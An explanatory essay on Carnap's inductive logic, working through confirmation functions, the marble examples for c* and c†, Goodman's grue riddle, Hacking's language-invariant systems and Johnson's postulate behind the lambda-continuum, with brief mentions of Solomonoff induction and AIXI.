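# Carnap's inductive logic and what Solomonoff induction, AIXI and logical induction inherited from it

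## Carnap's question and four tests for a general rule of induction

Inductive logic is the study of how strongly evidence supports a conclusion that it does not guarantee. The German-American philosopher Rudolf Carnap worked on it from the early 1940s until his death in 1970, and wanted its rules to be as exact as those of deductive logic. Ray Solomonoff, who had studied with Carnap, took up the idea in the 1960s, using computer programs where Carnap had used logical sentences. Two later systems build on related ideas. AIXI is Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an agent that chooses actions by expected reward, using probabilities much like Solomonoff's. Logical induction is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them.

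A traveller who has seen only white swans expects the next swan to be white, but a black swan tomorrow would not contradict her past observations. David Hume pointed out in the 18th century that adding the premise that nature is uniform does not justify her prediction, because the only grounds for believing that premise are past observations, and extending those to the future is the step in question. Carnap accepted this. In *On Inductive Logic* (1945), he wrote that no general principle can turn induction into deduction, and that a false prediction does not show that the procedure behind it was incorrect. He wanted a rule that gives, for any hypothesis h and evidence e, the degree from 0 to 1 to which e supports h, written c(h, e). Such a rule is called a confirmation function.

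### Two concepts of probability

Carnap thought philosophers had quarrelled for decades over the meaning of "probability" because the word has two meanings. In *Probability as a Guide in Life*, he gave the example of a physicist who gives a probability of 0.03 that a hydrogen molecule's energy lies in a certain interval, meaning that 3 per cent of the molecules are in that state. A scientist who calls one hypothesis more probable than another, given certain observations, means that the observations support it more strongly. Carnap called this support "probability1" and long-run frequency "probability2", and his inductive logic concerns only probability1.

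Evidential and physical probability can differ. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probability and Induction* gives an example from the philosopher Patrick Maher, in which someone knows that a coin has either two heads or two tails, but not which. Relative to what the person knows, the probability of heads is 1/2, but the physical probability is already 0 or 1. If the person glimpses a head on one side, the evidential probability rises to 1 and the physical probability stays the same.

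On the logical interpretation of probability, which John Maynard Keynes had defended in 1921, support is a relation between statements, like implication but weaker. Carnap made the comparison exact using state-descriptions, which are all the complete descriptions of a small world that a given language can express. The range of a sentence is the set of state-descriptions in which it holds. If the whole range of e lies inside the range of h, then e implies h. If three quarters of it lies inside, e supports h to degree 3/4. Once a language and its rules single out one function c, those rules alone make "c(h, e) = 3/4" true or false, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* explains, so no experiment bears on it.

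But "three quarters" of a set of descriptions has no meaning until someone decides how much each description counts.

### Why everything rests on the prior

Suppose a lamp flashes three times, each time red (R) or green (G). There are eight complete descriptions, from RRR to GGG. A prior, which Carnap called a measure function, gives each of them a positive weight before anyone has looked at the lamp, with the weights adding up to 1. Evidence then does one simple thing: it strikes out the descriptions that conflict with it, and the survivors' weights grow in proportion until they again add up to 1. This is conditioning. With m for the prior, the rule is

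c(h, e) = m(e and h) / m(e).

After two red flashes only RRR and RRG survive, so the forecast for the last flash depends entirely on how the prior had weighted those two. Here are three priors and what follows from each:

| Prior | Weight of RRR, and of GGG | Weight of each of the other six | Probability of a third red after two reds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| Tilted towards uniformity | 1/5 | 1/10 | 2/3 |
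| Tilted towards variety | 1/20 | 3/20 | 1/4 |

In the middle row, for example, the survivors have weights 1/5 and 1/10, and 1/5 is two thirds of their sum. All three priors satisfy every axiom of probability and give red and green equal chances on the first flash, but they then give different forecasts from the same evidence. With the even prior, the forecast stays at 1/2 whatever the lamp has done. Carnap rejected this prior because adopting it means resolving never to learn from experience, though it may look like the honest choice for someone who knows nothing.

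The axioms and the conditioning rule keep degrees of belief consistent, but what anyone learns depends on the prior. Bayesians treat learning as conditioning on a prior. Their usual view, as Sterkenburg (2026) describes it in *Solomonoff Induction*, goes back to Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage, and holds that rationality requires coherent degrees of belief and conditioning but leaves the prior open. On this view, the prior expresses a person's assumptions about the world, and any such assumptions suit some circumstances and not others. A similar lesson in machine learning, called "no free lunch", is that a learning algorithm that does well in some possible circumstances relies on assumptions that make it fail in others. Carnap hoped to use logic to narrow the choice of prior a good deal further, and Solomonoff hoped to do so with the theory of computation.

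### What a machine can compute

That theory starts from the Turing machine, an imaginary device that Alan Turing described in 1936. It has an unlimited tape of squares and a finite table of instructions. At each step the machine reads the symbol in one square, and the table specifies what it writes there, which way it moves and which instruction comes next. Depending on the input, a machine may stop and leave an answer on the tape or run for ever, and no general procedure can determine in every case which will happen.

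A function is computable if some Turing machine, given any input, stops after finitely many steps with the right output. Probabilities can have endless decimal expansions, so a machine that computes them also receives a desired accuracy and must return a value at least that close. An infinite sequence of flashes is computable if a machine can return the colour at any given position. Strict alternation between red and green is computable, and so is a sequence with red on the prime-numbered flashes and green on the rest, though counting reds and greens would not reveal that pattern. There are far more infinite sequences than machines, so no machine can generate most of them.

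An instruction table is a finite text, so one machine can take another machine's table as input and carry it out. A universal machine can do this for every Turing machine. Ordinary computers would be universal if their memory were unlimited. There are infinitely many universal machines, and they encode instructions differently, so a program that is short on one may be long on another. This matters because one model in Solomonoff's *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (1964) sets the prior probability of a string of symbols by the lengths of the inputs that make a universal machine print it.

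### Two readings of Carnap's aim

Many readers have thought that Carnap wanted one rule of induction for all data. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen described this ideal as a rule that leads from particular data to general conclusions, compels any rational person, and needs nothing beyond the data. He added that no such rule exists. Sterkenburg (2018) quotes him in *Universal Prediction* and concludes that Carnap, too, failed to supply one. According to Sterkenburg, Hilary Putnam, whose 1963 proof became the best-known objection to Carnap's program, also thought Carnap was seeking something like a universal formal method.

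Solomonoff's reading was friendlier but broadly similar. He wrote in *Notes on Scientific Method* that Carnap represented each possible universe as a long string of symbols and held that science needed only a probability function over such strings, so scientific laws were not strictly necessary. He added that Carnap regarded his first function as just a beginning, because it could handle only the regularities of a repeated coin toss. Solomonoff slightly overstated Carnap's view of laws, since Carnap held in 1945 that predictions can be made without laws but that laws are still useful for finding good predictions.

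Carnap's own words give the ambitious reading some support. In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), his main book on the subject, he described the task as narrowing the class of confirmation functions and "finally selecting one of them". But the book also contains many disclaimers, many of which are collected in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Carnap wrote that degree of confirmation is relative to the language system as well as to the evidence. A linguistic framework, in his sense, is a vocabulary together with the rules for reasoning in it, and scientists have to adopt one before they can test anything. He presented the function he developed, c*, mainly as a concrete example, and said he was not claiming that it was the best possible or the only adequate one. He also observed in the preface that for any two inductive methods there are possible worlds in which bets placed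 by the first do better than bets placed by the second, which suggests he did not believe he had found the method for all worlds.

Carnap also did not think that c* solved Hume's problem of induction. He compared his system to Euclid's geometry, which put common beliefs about space into exact form two thousand years before Gauss examined whether they were true. An exact system of induction would likewise come first, and the question of its validity later. His claims were still modest in 1966. In a passage that Sterkenburg reproduces, he wrote that no machine could take in observations and invent the theories that explain them, but that a mechanical procedure could in many cases calculate how strongly given evidence confirms a given hypothesis.

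The modest reading fits more of what Carnap wrote, especially his later work, in which he admitted ever larger families of functions. The common verdict that the program stalled depends on which reading is right. Putnam proved that no single computable rule can learn every computable pattern, so the program could not have succeeded if its goal was to find one. His proof is a much weaker objection if the goal was to lay out exactly what follows from a chosen language and chosen assumptions, since Carnap had already granted that every method does badly in some circumstances.

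The modest program also has a weakness, because it shifts the hard question from the evidence to the framework, where scientists need a reason to choose one vocabulary and set of weights over others. Carnap came to treat this choice as a serious problem of applied inductive logic. If a logic of confirmation cannot help with it, scientists can use that logic to work out what their assumptions commit them to, but they have to find the assumptions elsewhere.

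### Four questions

Carnap's functions, Solomonoff's prior, AIXI and logical induction look very unlike one another on paper. Four questions put them on a common footing:

1. Do the predictions change when someone redescribes the same facts?
2. What free choice remains, and what fixes it?
3. Which regularities can the system learn, universal laws included?
4. Can anyone compute it?

Describing the same events differently can change their probabilities, even in very simple cases. Someone who sorts the lamp's flashes into red and not-red, and splits belief evenly for lack of evidence, gives red a probability of 1/2, but would give it 1/3 if they sorted the same flashes into red, green and blue. The old principle of indifference allows both even splits and so leads to contradictions, and Carnap abandoned it as a general principle. Language dependence is a difference in predictions that comes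 only from the vocabulary, encoding or machine. It may fade as evidence accumulates or it may be permanent. Even when it fades, the speed matters because people act on limited evidence.

Any system leaves some freedom, so it matters whether logic, past success, convenience or only taste settles the remaining choices. Carnap saw compelling reasons for treating all individuals alike, so that it makes no difference which particular swans were white. For the last step, choosing c* from the remaining functions, he said that only the consequences could justify the choice.

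A forecaster of successive outcomes learns if its probabilities converge to the right ones. The probability it gives to the colour that comes next should approach 1 if the sequence follows a fixed pattern, and should approach the true chance if the sequence is governed by chance. Sterkenburg distinguishes two meanings of "performs well in all cases". A method is universally reliable if it does nearly as well as someone who knew the true source of the data, whatever that source is. It is universally optimal if it never does much worse than any rival method, which is a weaker requirement because every method may do badly on some data. Even a forecaster that becomes nearly certain that the next swan will be white can give probability zero to the universal law that all swans are white, as c* does in an infinite universe.

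Computability also comes in degrees. For languages that contain only simple properties, Carnap had an effective procedure, a set of fixed rules that yields the value of c* in finitely many steps. He warned that such a procedure can be useless in practice. Three yes-or-no properties and seven individuals give 8⁷ state-descriptions, a little over two million, and he had to devise a shortcut to avoid checking each one. Other systems have values that no machine can calculate even with unlimited time, or that a machine can approximate but with no way to tell how close it is.

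The same feature can help a system on one of these questions and hurt it on another. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) starts from two natural demands on a useful inductive logic. Its language should be rich enough for the hypotheses scientists care about, which the paper takes to mean at least as rich as elementary arithmetic, and its probability function should be computable. These demands are incompatible for the class of functions that Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir defined on such languages, because no function in the class is computable, or even definable in the language of arithmetic. The paper traces this incompatibility to one condition, which requires the probability of a general statement to equal the limit of the probabilities of longer and longer lists of its instances. Carnap had used the same kind of limit to assign probabilities to laws in an infinite universe.

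## Carnap's function c* and how its answers change with the language

A world of four marbles, a, b, c and d, is small enough to work out c* by hand. Suppose the language has a single predicate, or word for a property, which is B for "is black". A state-description specifies whether each marble is black, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 of them. Many of the 16 differ only in which marble is which. For example, "only a is not black" and "only b is not black" both describe a world with three black marbles and one of another colour. Carnap grouped all such variants together and called each group a structure-description. With one predicate, the groups differ only in their number of black marbles, from 0 to 4, so there are five structure-descriptions.

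According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pierre-Simon Laplace defined probability in 1814 as the number of favourable cases divided by the number of equally possible cases. His definition doesn't specify which cases to treat as equally possible. Treating the 16 state-descriptions as equally possible gives the confirmation function c†. Treating the five structure-descriptions as equally possible, and dividing the probability of each evenly among its state-descriptions, gives c*.

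| Black marbles | Number of state-descriptions | Weight of each under c† | Weight of each under c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1/16 | 1/5 |
| 3 | 4 | 1/16 | 1/20 |
| 2 | 6 | 1/16 | 1/30 |
| 1 | 4 | 1/16 | 1/20 |
| 0 | 1 | 1/16 | 1/5 |

If a, b and c turn out to be black, two state-descriptions remain possible, one in which d is black and one in which it is not. Under c†, each has weight 1/16, so the probability that d is black is 1/2, the same as before any observation. Under c*, their weights are 1/5 and 1/20. The first is four fifths of the sum, so the probability that d is black is 4/5. If the marbles are observed one at a time, the probability under c* that the next one is black rises from 1/2 before any observation to 2/3, then 3/4, then 4/5.

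In general, if s of the n marbles observed so far are black, c* assigns a probability of (s + 1)/(n + 2) to the next one being black. This is Laplace's rule of succession. Laplace derived it differently, by assuming that the unknown chance of a success is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Both his assumption and Carnap's equal weights for structure-descriptions make every possible number of successes equally probable.

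The answer is 4/5 however many marbles are still in the bag, because Carnap showed that a sentence about named individuals, with no "all" or "some" in it, has the same prior weight in every finite language that contains those names.

### Carnap's reasons for choosing c*

Carnap arrived at c* in two steps, and he was much surer of the first. The first was to require that all the state-descriptions in one group have equal weight. He called this symmetry, and statisticians now call it exchangeability. If the evidence concerns only the individuals a and b, there is no logical reason to think c more likely than d to have a given property. Carnap thought every author on the subject had taken this for granted, usually without saying so. The English logician W. E. Johnson had stated it in 1924 as a "permutation postulate". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carnap had read the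 passage and taken notes on it, but had forgotten it by the late 1940s.

Symmetry alone does not ensure learning from experience. The function c† is symmetric but does not allow such learning. The lamp prior tilted towards variety is also symmetric, yet under it two red flashes made a third less likely. With infinitely many individuals, symmetry guarantees that seeing a black marble never lowers the probability that the next is black, but it may leave that probability unchanged.

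The rise comes from the second step, which gives the five groups equal shares. Only one state-description makes all four marbles black, while six make exactly two of them black, so before any evidence comes in, c* gives the uniform world six times the weight of any particular evenly mixed one. In his 1950 book, Carnap offered this preference for uniformity as a replacement for the old metaphysical principle that nature is uniform. It can replace that principle only for someone who already accepts the equal shares, and Carnap admitted that no principle of logic requires anyone to accept them. The marbles are all alike as far as logic goes, but the structure-descriptions are not, since one has a single member and another has six. Carnap could not appeal to simplicity either, because c† has the simpler definition. He thought that Ludwig Wittgenstein had meant c† in the *Tractatus*, without working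 out its consequences.

Carnap defended c* by comparing its consequences with those of two extremes. One is c†, which comes from the even prior of the lamp example. He had rejected that prior because observations never change its predictions. The other is the rule of expecting exactly the frequency observed so far. Under this rule, after three black marbles in three draws, the fourth is certain to be black, which Carnap found hardly acceptable. The values of c* lie in between, starting at the purely logical value and moving towards the observed frequency as the sample grows.

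Carnap also cared about the variety of the evidence. Heating six different metals is a better test of whether all metals expand when heated than heating iron a hundred times. The philosopher Ernest Nagel had doubted that any numerical measure could adequately account for variety, and had set out nine possible samples drawn from two kinds of specimen. Carnap made some assumptions about the form of the law and calculated c* for all nine. A hundred specimens, fifty of each kind, supported the law more than four times as strongly as two hundred specimens with 198 of one kind and 2 of the other.

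These are good reasons for preferring c* to c† but, as Carnap knew, weaker reasons for preferring it to all other functions. Hans Reichenbach had defended induction on the grounds that his own rule must approach the true long-run frequency, if there is one. Carnap replied that infinitely many rules, including c*, have this property, and that they disagree about every finite sample. He wanted to compare rules by their total winnings from a comprehensive system of bets, but in 1945 he had no exact version of this test.

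### How a richer vocabulary slows learning

Adding predicates to the language changes the values of c*, though adding marbles does not. If the language gains a second predicate, "is made of glass", there are four complete kinds of marble: black glass, black but not glass, glass but not black, and neither. With p independent predicates there are 2^p kinds, which Carnap called Q-properties. A property's width, in his terminology, is the number of Q-properties it covers. "Black" covers half of them, so its width is 2^(p−1).

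A structure-description in this language is a list of how many marbles there are of each kind, and c* gives every such list the same weight. If s of n observed marbles are black, the probability that the next is black becomes

(s + 2^(p−1)) / (n + 2^p).

c* gives the same result as adding one imaginary marble of each kind to the observed sample and taking the frequencies in the enlarged sample. The more kinds there are, the more real marbles it takes to outweigh the imaginary ones.

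| Predicates | Kinds | Probability of a fourth black marble after three | Run of black marbles needed to reach 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4/5, or 0.80 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 5/7, or 0.71 | 6 |
| 3 | 8 | 7/11, or 0.64 | 12 |
| 5 | 32 | 19/35, or 0.54 | 48 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 515/1,027, or 0.50 | 1,536 |

The observations in this example cover only colour. The other nine predicates could be about weight, smell or country of manufacture, yet including them in the language removes almost all the effect that three black marbles would otherwise have on the probability that the next is black. Each added predicate doubles the number of consecutive black marbles needed to reach a given probability. With 26 predicates, a million black marbles in a row raise the probability that the next is black to only 0.507.

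General laws fare worse. Suppose there are 100 marbles and the first ten are black. In the language with one predicate, the law that all 100 are black has probability 11/101, or about 0.11. Adding a second predicate lowers that to 0.015, and adding a third lowers it to less than 0.0005.

In any one language, the effect wears off as observations come to outnumber kinds, so people who use c* with different vocabularies of this sort will eventually agree on the observed frequency. But no sample size guarantees that their estimates will be close for every choice of vocabulary, because for any sample there is a language with enough kinds to keep its user's estimate near 1/2.

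Carnap had a good reason for making the answer depend on width. Applying Laplace's rule to every property alike leads to a contradiction. Before any evidence, the rule gives a probability of 1/2 to "black", 1/2 to "black and glass" and 1/2 to "black and not glass", but the last two must add up to the first. Counting kinds instead gives 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, which is consistent. But the dependence on width also makes c* differ from one language to another.

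The philosopher Wesley Salmon turned this into a formal objection. He showed that c* can give incompatible values to the same sentences in two languages with the same names for individuals but different predicates. His result covers a class of functions from the λ family, to which c* belongs. *Descriptive completeness and inductive methods* (1964) answers him on Carnap's behalf. It argues that two languages that conflict in this way cannot both be complete enough, that a rule always picks out a more complete one, and that equally complete languages never conflict.

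We can check the claim about equally complete languages in a small case. If we drop "glass", we can take as primitive, meaning undefined, a word for marbles that are either both black and glass or neither. Together with "black", the new word still sorts the marbles into the same four kinds, so every value of c* stays the same. It counts in Carnap's favour that changing the primitive terms doesn't change c* as long as the new terms draw the same finest distinctions.

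The rule of choosing the more complete language is less attractive. For the marbles, it always favours the vocabulary in which people learn more slowly. Only a language with a predicate for every independent property of marbles would fully satisfy the rule, and nobody has such a language. If the list of properties has no end, then as predicates are added, the probability of another black marble after any fixed run of black marbles approaches 1/2, the value that led Carnap to reject c†.

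A better defence comes from one of Carnap's theorems. If the three black marbles also agreed in all nine other properties, and we already know that the next marble shares those nine, then c* again gives a probability of 4/5 that it is black, even with ten predicates. The near-worthless forecast of 0.50 is for someone who knows nothing about the next marble, and perhaps they should be cautious in a world with 1,024 kinds of marble.

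This defence is limited, however, because under the same theorem a marble that differs in even one of the nine respects carries no weight. In the language with "black" and "glass", if someone has seen a hundred black glass marbles and no others, the next marble has a probability of 0.98 of being black. If the person then learns that it is made of clay, the probability drops to 1/2, as though there had been no evidence. Most people would be less certain about a clay marble than about a glass one, but they would still put the probability above 1/2.

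Carnap's last system, published in 1980 after his death, partly remedies this dependence on language. It places properties such as colours in a space with distances, and gives each one a width that depends on the region it covers. Someone who coins ten words for shades of blue would then have no reason to change the width of green. However, somebody has to supply the distances, because they can't be derived from logic alone.

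### Goodman's new riddle of induction

So far, every change in the answer has come from changing the number of kinds, but the philosopher Nelson Goodman found a redescription that reverses the prediction without changing that number. He presented it to Carnap and to Carl Hempel, who was developing his own theory of confirmation, soon after their 1945 papers came out. French's *Philosophy as Conceptual Engineering* (2015) traces the discussion to a 1946 scientific meeting in St. Louis, after which the three continued it by letter.

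Goodman (1946), in *A Query on Confirmation*, imagined someone who draws a marble from a bowl on each of the 99 days up to and including VE Day, in May 1945, and gets a red one every time. He then defined a predicate S. A marble is S if it is drawn by VE Day and is red, or is drawn later and is not red. All 99 marbles are therefore S as well as red. If they support the prediction that the next marble is red, they should equally support the prediction that it is S. But the next marble is drawn after VE Day, so it can be S only if it is not red.

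Goodman later gave the puzzle its famous form with emeralds and the word "grue". An emerald is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a certain date, or if it is blue and nobody does. To keep the sums simple, suppose that every emerald is either green or blue, and that people have examined ten emeralds before the date and found them all green.

Two people have examined the same ten emeralds. The first person's only predicate is "green", and all ten emeralds were green, so c* gives a probability of (10 + 1)/(10 + 2) = 11/12 that the next one is green. The second person's only predicate is "grue", and all ten were grue, so c* gives the same probability that the next one is grue. If the next examination falls after the date in the definition of "grue", a grue emerald is a blue one. The second person then gives 11/12 to blue, even though both people have the same evidence and formula,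 and each has one predicate of width 1.

A world of four emeralds makes the cause visible. Let the first three examinations come before the date and the fourth after it.

| Colours, in order of examination | Weight with "green" primitive | Weight with "grue" primitive |
|---|---|---|
| Green, green, green, green | 1/5 | 1/20 |
| Green, green, green, blue | 1/20 | 1/5 |
| Blue, green, green, green | 1/20 | 1/30 |

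The first two rows have swapped weights, because the world that is uniform in one vocabulary has an exception in the other. If we describe the emeralds by colour, symmetry requires the second and third rows to have the same weight, since both have three green emeralds and one blue. In the grue vocabulary, the second row has four grue emeralds and the third has only two, so symmetry does not require equal weights. This is more troubling for Carnap than the swap, because he had called the reasons for symmetry compelling, and which priors count as symmetrical also depends on the choice of predicates.

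Goodman acknowledged that no single language would contain a contradiction. The theories he was criticising required their primitive predicates to be logically independent, so "red" and S could not both be primitive in one language. With "red" as the primitive, c* gives the hundredth marble a probability of only 1/101 of being S. But he thought the independence requirement helped little, because he considered a language with S alone "quite as admissible" as one with "red" alone.

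His paper also contains a less famous example, which Hempel had helped to shape and which needs no artificial predicate. A machine tosses up one ball a minute, and every third ball is red. After 96 tosses, most observers would confidently expect two more balls of another colour and then a red one. If each toss counts as an individual, c* uses only the totals, 32 red and 64 not red, and gives that sequence a probability of about 0.15. More tosses in the same pattern would barely raise it. If each block of three tosses counts as an individual, all 32 blocks so far have had the same pattern, and c* gives a probability of 33/34, or about 0.97, that the next block will have it too.

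Requiring the evidence to include everything observed would add the order of the tosses, which the first description leaves out, but Goodman saw that it would also support projecting arbitrary patterns. Suppose the 96 colours had followed no pattern. Someone could still count the whole series as a single individual and introduce a predicate for having exactly those colours in that order. The only individual observed so far would have that property, so c* would give a probability of 2/3 that the next 96 tosses would repeat the series exactly. And if the evidence includes the date of each toss, nothing can ever happen twice. People project some patterns and ignore others, and Goodman complained that nobody had stated the rule by which they choose.

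### Carnap's two replies

Carnap first replied, in 1947, by restricting inductive logic to purely qualitative properties, those that can be expressed without mentioning any particular individual, place or time. This restriction admits "green" but excludes "grue", whose definition mentions a date, and S, whose definition mentions VE Day.

Goodman replied that the result of the test depends on which words one starts with. Suppose "bleen" applies to emeralds that are examined before the date and are blue, and to emeralds that are not examined before the date and are green. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as applying to grue emeralds examined before the date and to bleen ones otherwise, so for that speaker "green" is the word whose definition mentions a date. Each pair of words can be defined from the other in the same way, so the form of the definitions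 cannot show which pair is qualitative.

I think Goodman wins this exchange on purely logical grounds. Carnap needs some properties to be qualitative in themselves, whatever words anyone uses. MacBride (2021), in *Rudolf Carnap and David Lewis on Metaphysics*, argues that Carnap's reply rested on a metaphysics of simple properties, which is surprising for a philosopher famous for rejecting metaphysics. On MacBride's account, the reply anticipated a view David Lewis defended in the 1980s. Lewis held that some properties are natural, meaning that things sharing them really resemble one another, and that other properties are less natural the longer the chain of definitions needed to reach them. On this view, green is more natural than grue because grue is defined in terms of green.

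If the world contains natural properties, Goodman's symmetry between green and grue is only verbal, and one of the two vocabularies is better. I think this is the most plausible view of emeralds. But it is a claim about the world, and examining emeralds before the date in grue's definition could not support the claim that green is the natural property over the rival claim that grue is, because both fit every observation. Solomonoff's prior has a similar problem, because some universal machines have shorter programs for grue-like patterns than for ordinary ones.

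Goodman's symmetry can also be used against him. When two descriptions in physics mirror each other perfectly, physicists usually conclude that they describe the same facts, as when two observers in relative motion give different accounts of one collision. Someone could extend the grue vocabulary to everything, including grass, wavelengths and the way things look, until it mirrored ordinary speech in every detail. It would then be unclear whether that person and an ordinary speaker expect different things to happen. If they do, for example about the wavelength of light from the next emerald, that difference may break the symmetry and give a reason for preferring one vocabulary.

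This argument is serious for whole languages of science, but it helps c* much less, because Carnap had worked out c* for small languages with a few simple predicates. A language whose only predicate is "grue" has no terms for wavelengths, which the argument appeals to, and c* still gives "grue" a value that conflicts with the value for "green".

In his later reply, in work published in 1971, Carnap treated the matter as a choice of framework. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as the practical question of whether to reason inductively in a language whose primitive predicates only describe, such as "blue" and "green", or in one that also has predicates that mix description with location, such as "grue" and "bleen". Inductive logic begins after that choice. This reply is consistent with Carnap's earlier view that degrees of confirmation are relative to a language, and in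 it he claims much less than in his first reply. It does not answer Goodman's question of what makes one choice better than the other.

Experience can guide the choice of vocabulary, but only slowly, and only after the date in the definition of "grue" has passed. Suppose emeralds stay green after that date. The person whose sole primitive is "grue" has ten grue emeralds on record and begins to collect bleen ones. After ten bleen emeralds, c* gives a probability of 1/2 that the next will be green. It takes 120 to reach 11/12, the probability the person using "green" already had when the date passed. Had there been a thousand emeralds before the date, it would take a thousand more to return to 1/2. Meanwhile, anyone can define a new "grue" with a later date, and there is no evidence yet about emeralds after that date.

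Choosing between "green" and "grue" therefore causes a more serious disagreement than choosing between a small and a large vocabulary. People whose languages have different numbers of predicates learn at different rates, but their predictions converge as they make more observations of the same kind. Every green emerald observed before the date makes someone who uses "green" more confident that later emeralds will be green, and someone who uses "grue" more confident that they will be blue.

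The British statistician I. J. Good saw the general problem by 1950. French quotes his remark that, if one built the language to make Carnap's theory agree with his own, "All probability judgment would be pushed back into the construction of the language." Good meant this partly as a criticism, but he added that an electronic reasoning machine would need something like Carnap's theory. The machine's engineers would still have to choose its vocabulary, and their choice would determine many of the probabilities it assigned before it had any data.

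### Hacking's language-invariant system

In 1969 the philosopher Ian Hacking set out to construct versions of Carnap's systems that would not depend on any choice of primitive predicates or properties. He observed that Carnap's later systems assigned probabilities to the elements of a mathematical model instead of to sentences, but that these probabilities still varied with the properties chosen as primitive.

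Hacking connected this with another complaint, that Carnap's c(h, e) has a value for every hypothesis and every piece of evidence that doesn't contradict itself. Much evidence has no bearing on a given hypothesis, and it is odd for a logic of support to assign a number in such cases. Hacking wanted a function that has a value only where the evidence bears on the hypothesis. He sketched the mathematics for it and described "relativized" versions of Carnap's systems that stay the same under a change of language.

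The marble example suggests why giving up some of the values might help. Suppose c* uses only the distinctions relevant to a particular question, such as whether the next marble is black. After three black marbles, the probability that the next is black is then 4/5 whether the language has one predicate or ten, because the words for weight and smell are left out. A rich vocabulary therefore no longer slows learning. Somebody has to decide that weight and smell are irrelevant to colour, but scientists make such decisions all the time and can often defend them from experience.

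Grue is a harder case because the contradiction arises without any change of language. Suppose we ask whether the next emerald is green and whether it is grue. If the method treats the ten emeralds as bearing on both questions in the same way, it gives a probability of 11/12 that the next emerald is green and 11/12 that it is grue, and therefore blue. To avoid this, one has to say that the ten emeralds bear on the first question but not on the second, or at least not in the same way. That is surely right, but it requires a judgment about which properties the past is a guide to, and Goodman had asked what justifies that judgment.

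## The lambda-continuum and the choice among inductive methods

People who agree on a vocabulary may still learn from the same evidence at different speeds. Suppose two people sort marbles only into black and not black, and nine of the first ten marbles are black. One assigns a probability of 0.83 to the next marble being black, as c* does, and the other assigns 0.70. Neither violates the axioms of probability. In *The Continuum of Inductive Methods* (1952), Carnap put both rules into one infinite family whose members differ only in the value of a number, λ (lambda).

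If there are k kinds of marble, and n_i of the n marbles observed so far are of kind i, the probability that the next marble is of that kind is

(n_i + λ/k) / (n + λ).

David Lewis, in *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971), read this formula as the frequency of a given kind of marble after λ imaginary marbles, the same number of each kind, are added to the sample. Since c* adds one imaginary marble of each kind, it is the member of the continuum with λ = k, which is 2 here.

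| λ | Calculation for 9 black marbles in 10 | Probability that the next is black |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9/10 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 10/12 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 14/20 | 0.70 |
| Infinite | 1/2 | 0.50 |

The first row gives the observed frequency itself and the last gives c†, the two extremes that Carnap had compared with c*. In between, the probability is a weighted average of the observed frequency and the starting value 1/k, with equal weights when the number of observations equals λ. Ten observations with λ = 10 therefore give 0.70, halfway between 0.90 and 0.50.

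### Johnson's postulate

The formula follows from three assumptions, all of which W. E. Johnson had found before Carnap began. In 1924, Johnson proposed exchangeability and a "combination postulate", which makes every way of dividing the observations among the kinds equally probable. This gives the same predictions as c*. The philosopher C. D. Broad wrote in a review that he had rarely seen better mathematics or worse probability. Zabell writes in *W. E. Johnson's "Sufficientness" Postulate* (1984) that Johnson was also dissatisfied with the combination postulate and replaced it with a more general one in a paper published posthumously in 1932.

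I. J. Good later named the new assumption the "sufficientness" postulate. Under it, the probability that the next marble is red depends only on how many marbles have been observed and how many of those were red, not on how the rest divided into green and blue.

Suppose there are at least three kinds, and the rule treats all kinds alike. Write f(m) for the probability that the next marble is of a kind that has turned up m times in n draws. Now take a sample with r red and g green marbles, and compare it with one that has one more red and one fewer green. The probabilities of all the kinds add up to 1 in both cases, and the probability of blue is the same in both, so red must gain what green loses:

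f(r + 1) − f(r) = f(g) − f(g − 1).

Blue marbles can make up the rest of the sample, so r and g can vary separately. The equation can hold for all of their values only if every extra marble of a kind raises its probability by the same amount. In other words, f is linear: f(m) = a + bm. Adding up over the k kinds gives ka + bn = 1, and if we write λ for ka/b, Carnap's formula follows. (If b is 0, λ is infinite.)

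So far, λ could change from one draw to the next. Exchangeability prevents this because it requires red followed by green to be as probable as green followed by red. Multiplying out the two probabilities shows that they are equal for all counts only if λ is constant.

The argument fails when there are only two kinds. With n fixed, one more black marble means one fewer of the other kind, because no third kind can make up the difference. The postulate then adds nothing to exchangeability, since n and the number of black marbles determine the number of others. Suppose someone is sure that a coin lands heads either 90 or 10 per cent of the time, and thinks the two equally likely. After three tosses with no, one, two or three heads, the probability of heads next is 0.10, 0.18, 0.82 or 0.90. These values satisfy all three assumptions but do not lie on a straight line, so no λ produces them. For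 two kinds, linearity has to be assumed separately, as Carnap and Wolfgang Stegmüller did in 1959.

Carnap repeated Johnson's work without knowing it. In 1952 he assumed both the postulate and the formula, and soon afterwards his collaborator John Kemeny showed that they are equivalent when there are more than two kinds. Johnson's proof was a sketch with several gaps, which Zabell filled.

Zabell's version also covers negative values of λ, which arise when drawing from a finite bag without replacement. For example, the lamp prior tilted towards variety has λ = −6 and gives the same probabilities as drawing this way from a bag of three red and three green marbles. The prior tilted towards uniformity has λ = 4, and the even prior has infinite λ. Negative values are impossible if the observations can go on for ever, since the bag would run out.

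Good objected that Johnson's postulate ignores how the remaining observations are divided among the other types. Suppose a naturalist has caught ten butterflies, three of them blue. If the other seven all belong to one species, there are probably few species in the area. If they belong to seven different species, there are probably many more that the naturalist has not seen yet, and some of them will make up part of the next catch. Johnson himself had warned that the postulate would not fit every working problem.

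### Larger vocabularies and a fixed λ

Under c*, λ equals the number of kinds, so each new predicate doubles λ and slows learning. The λ-continuum avoids this by allowing λ to stay fixed however many kinds there are. If λ is always 2, three black marbles in a row give a probability of 4/5 that the next is black, whether the language has one predicate or ten.

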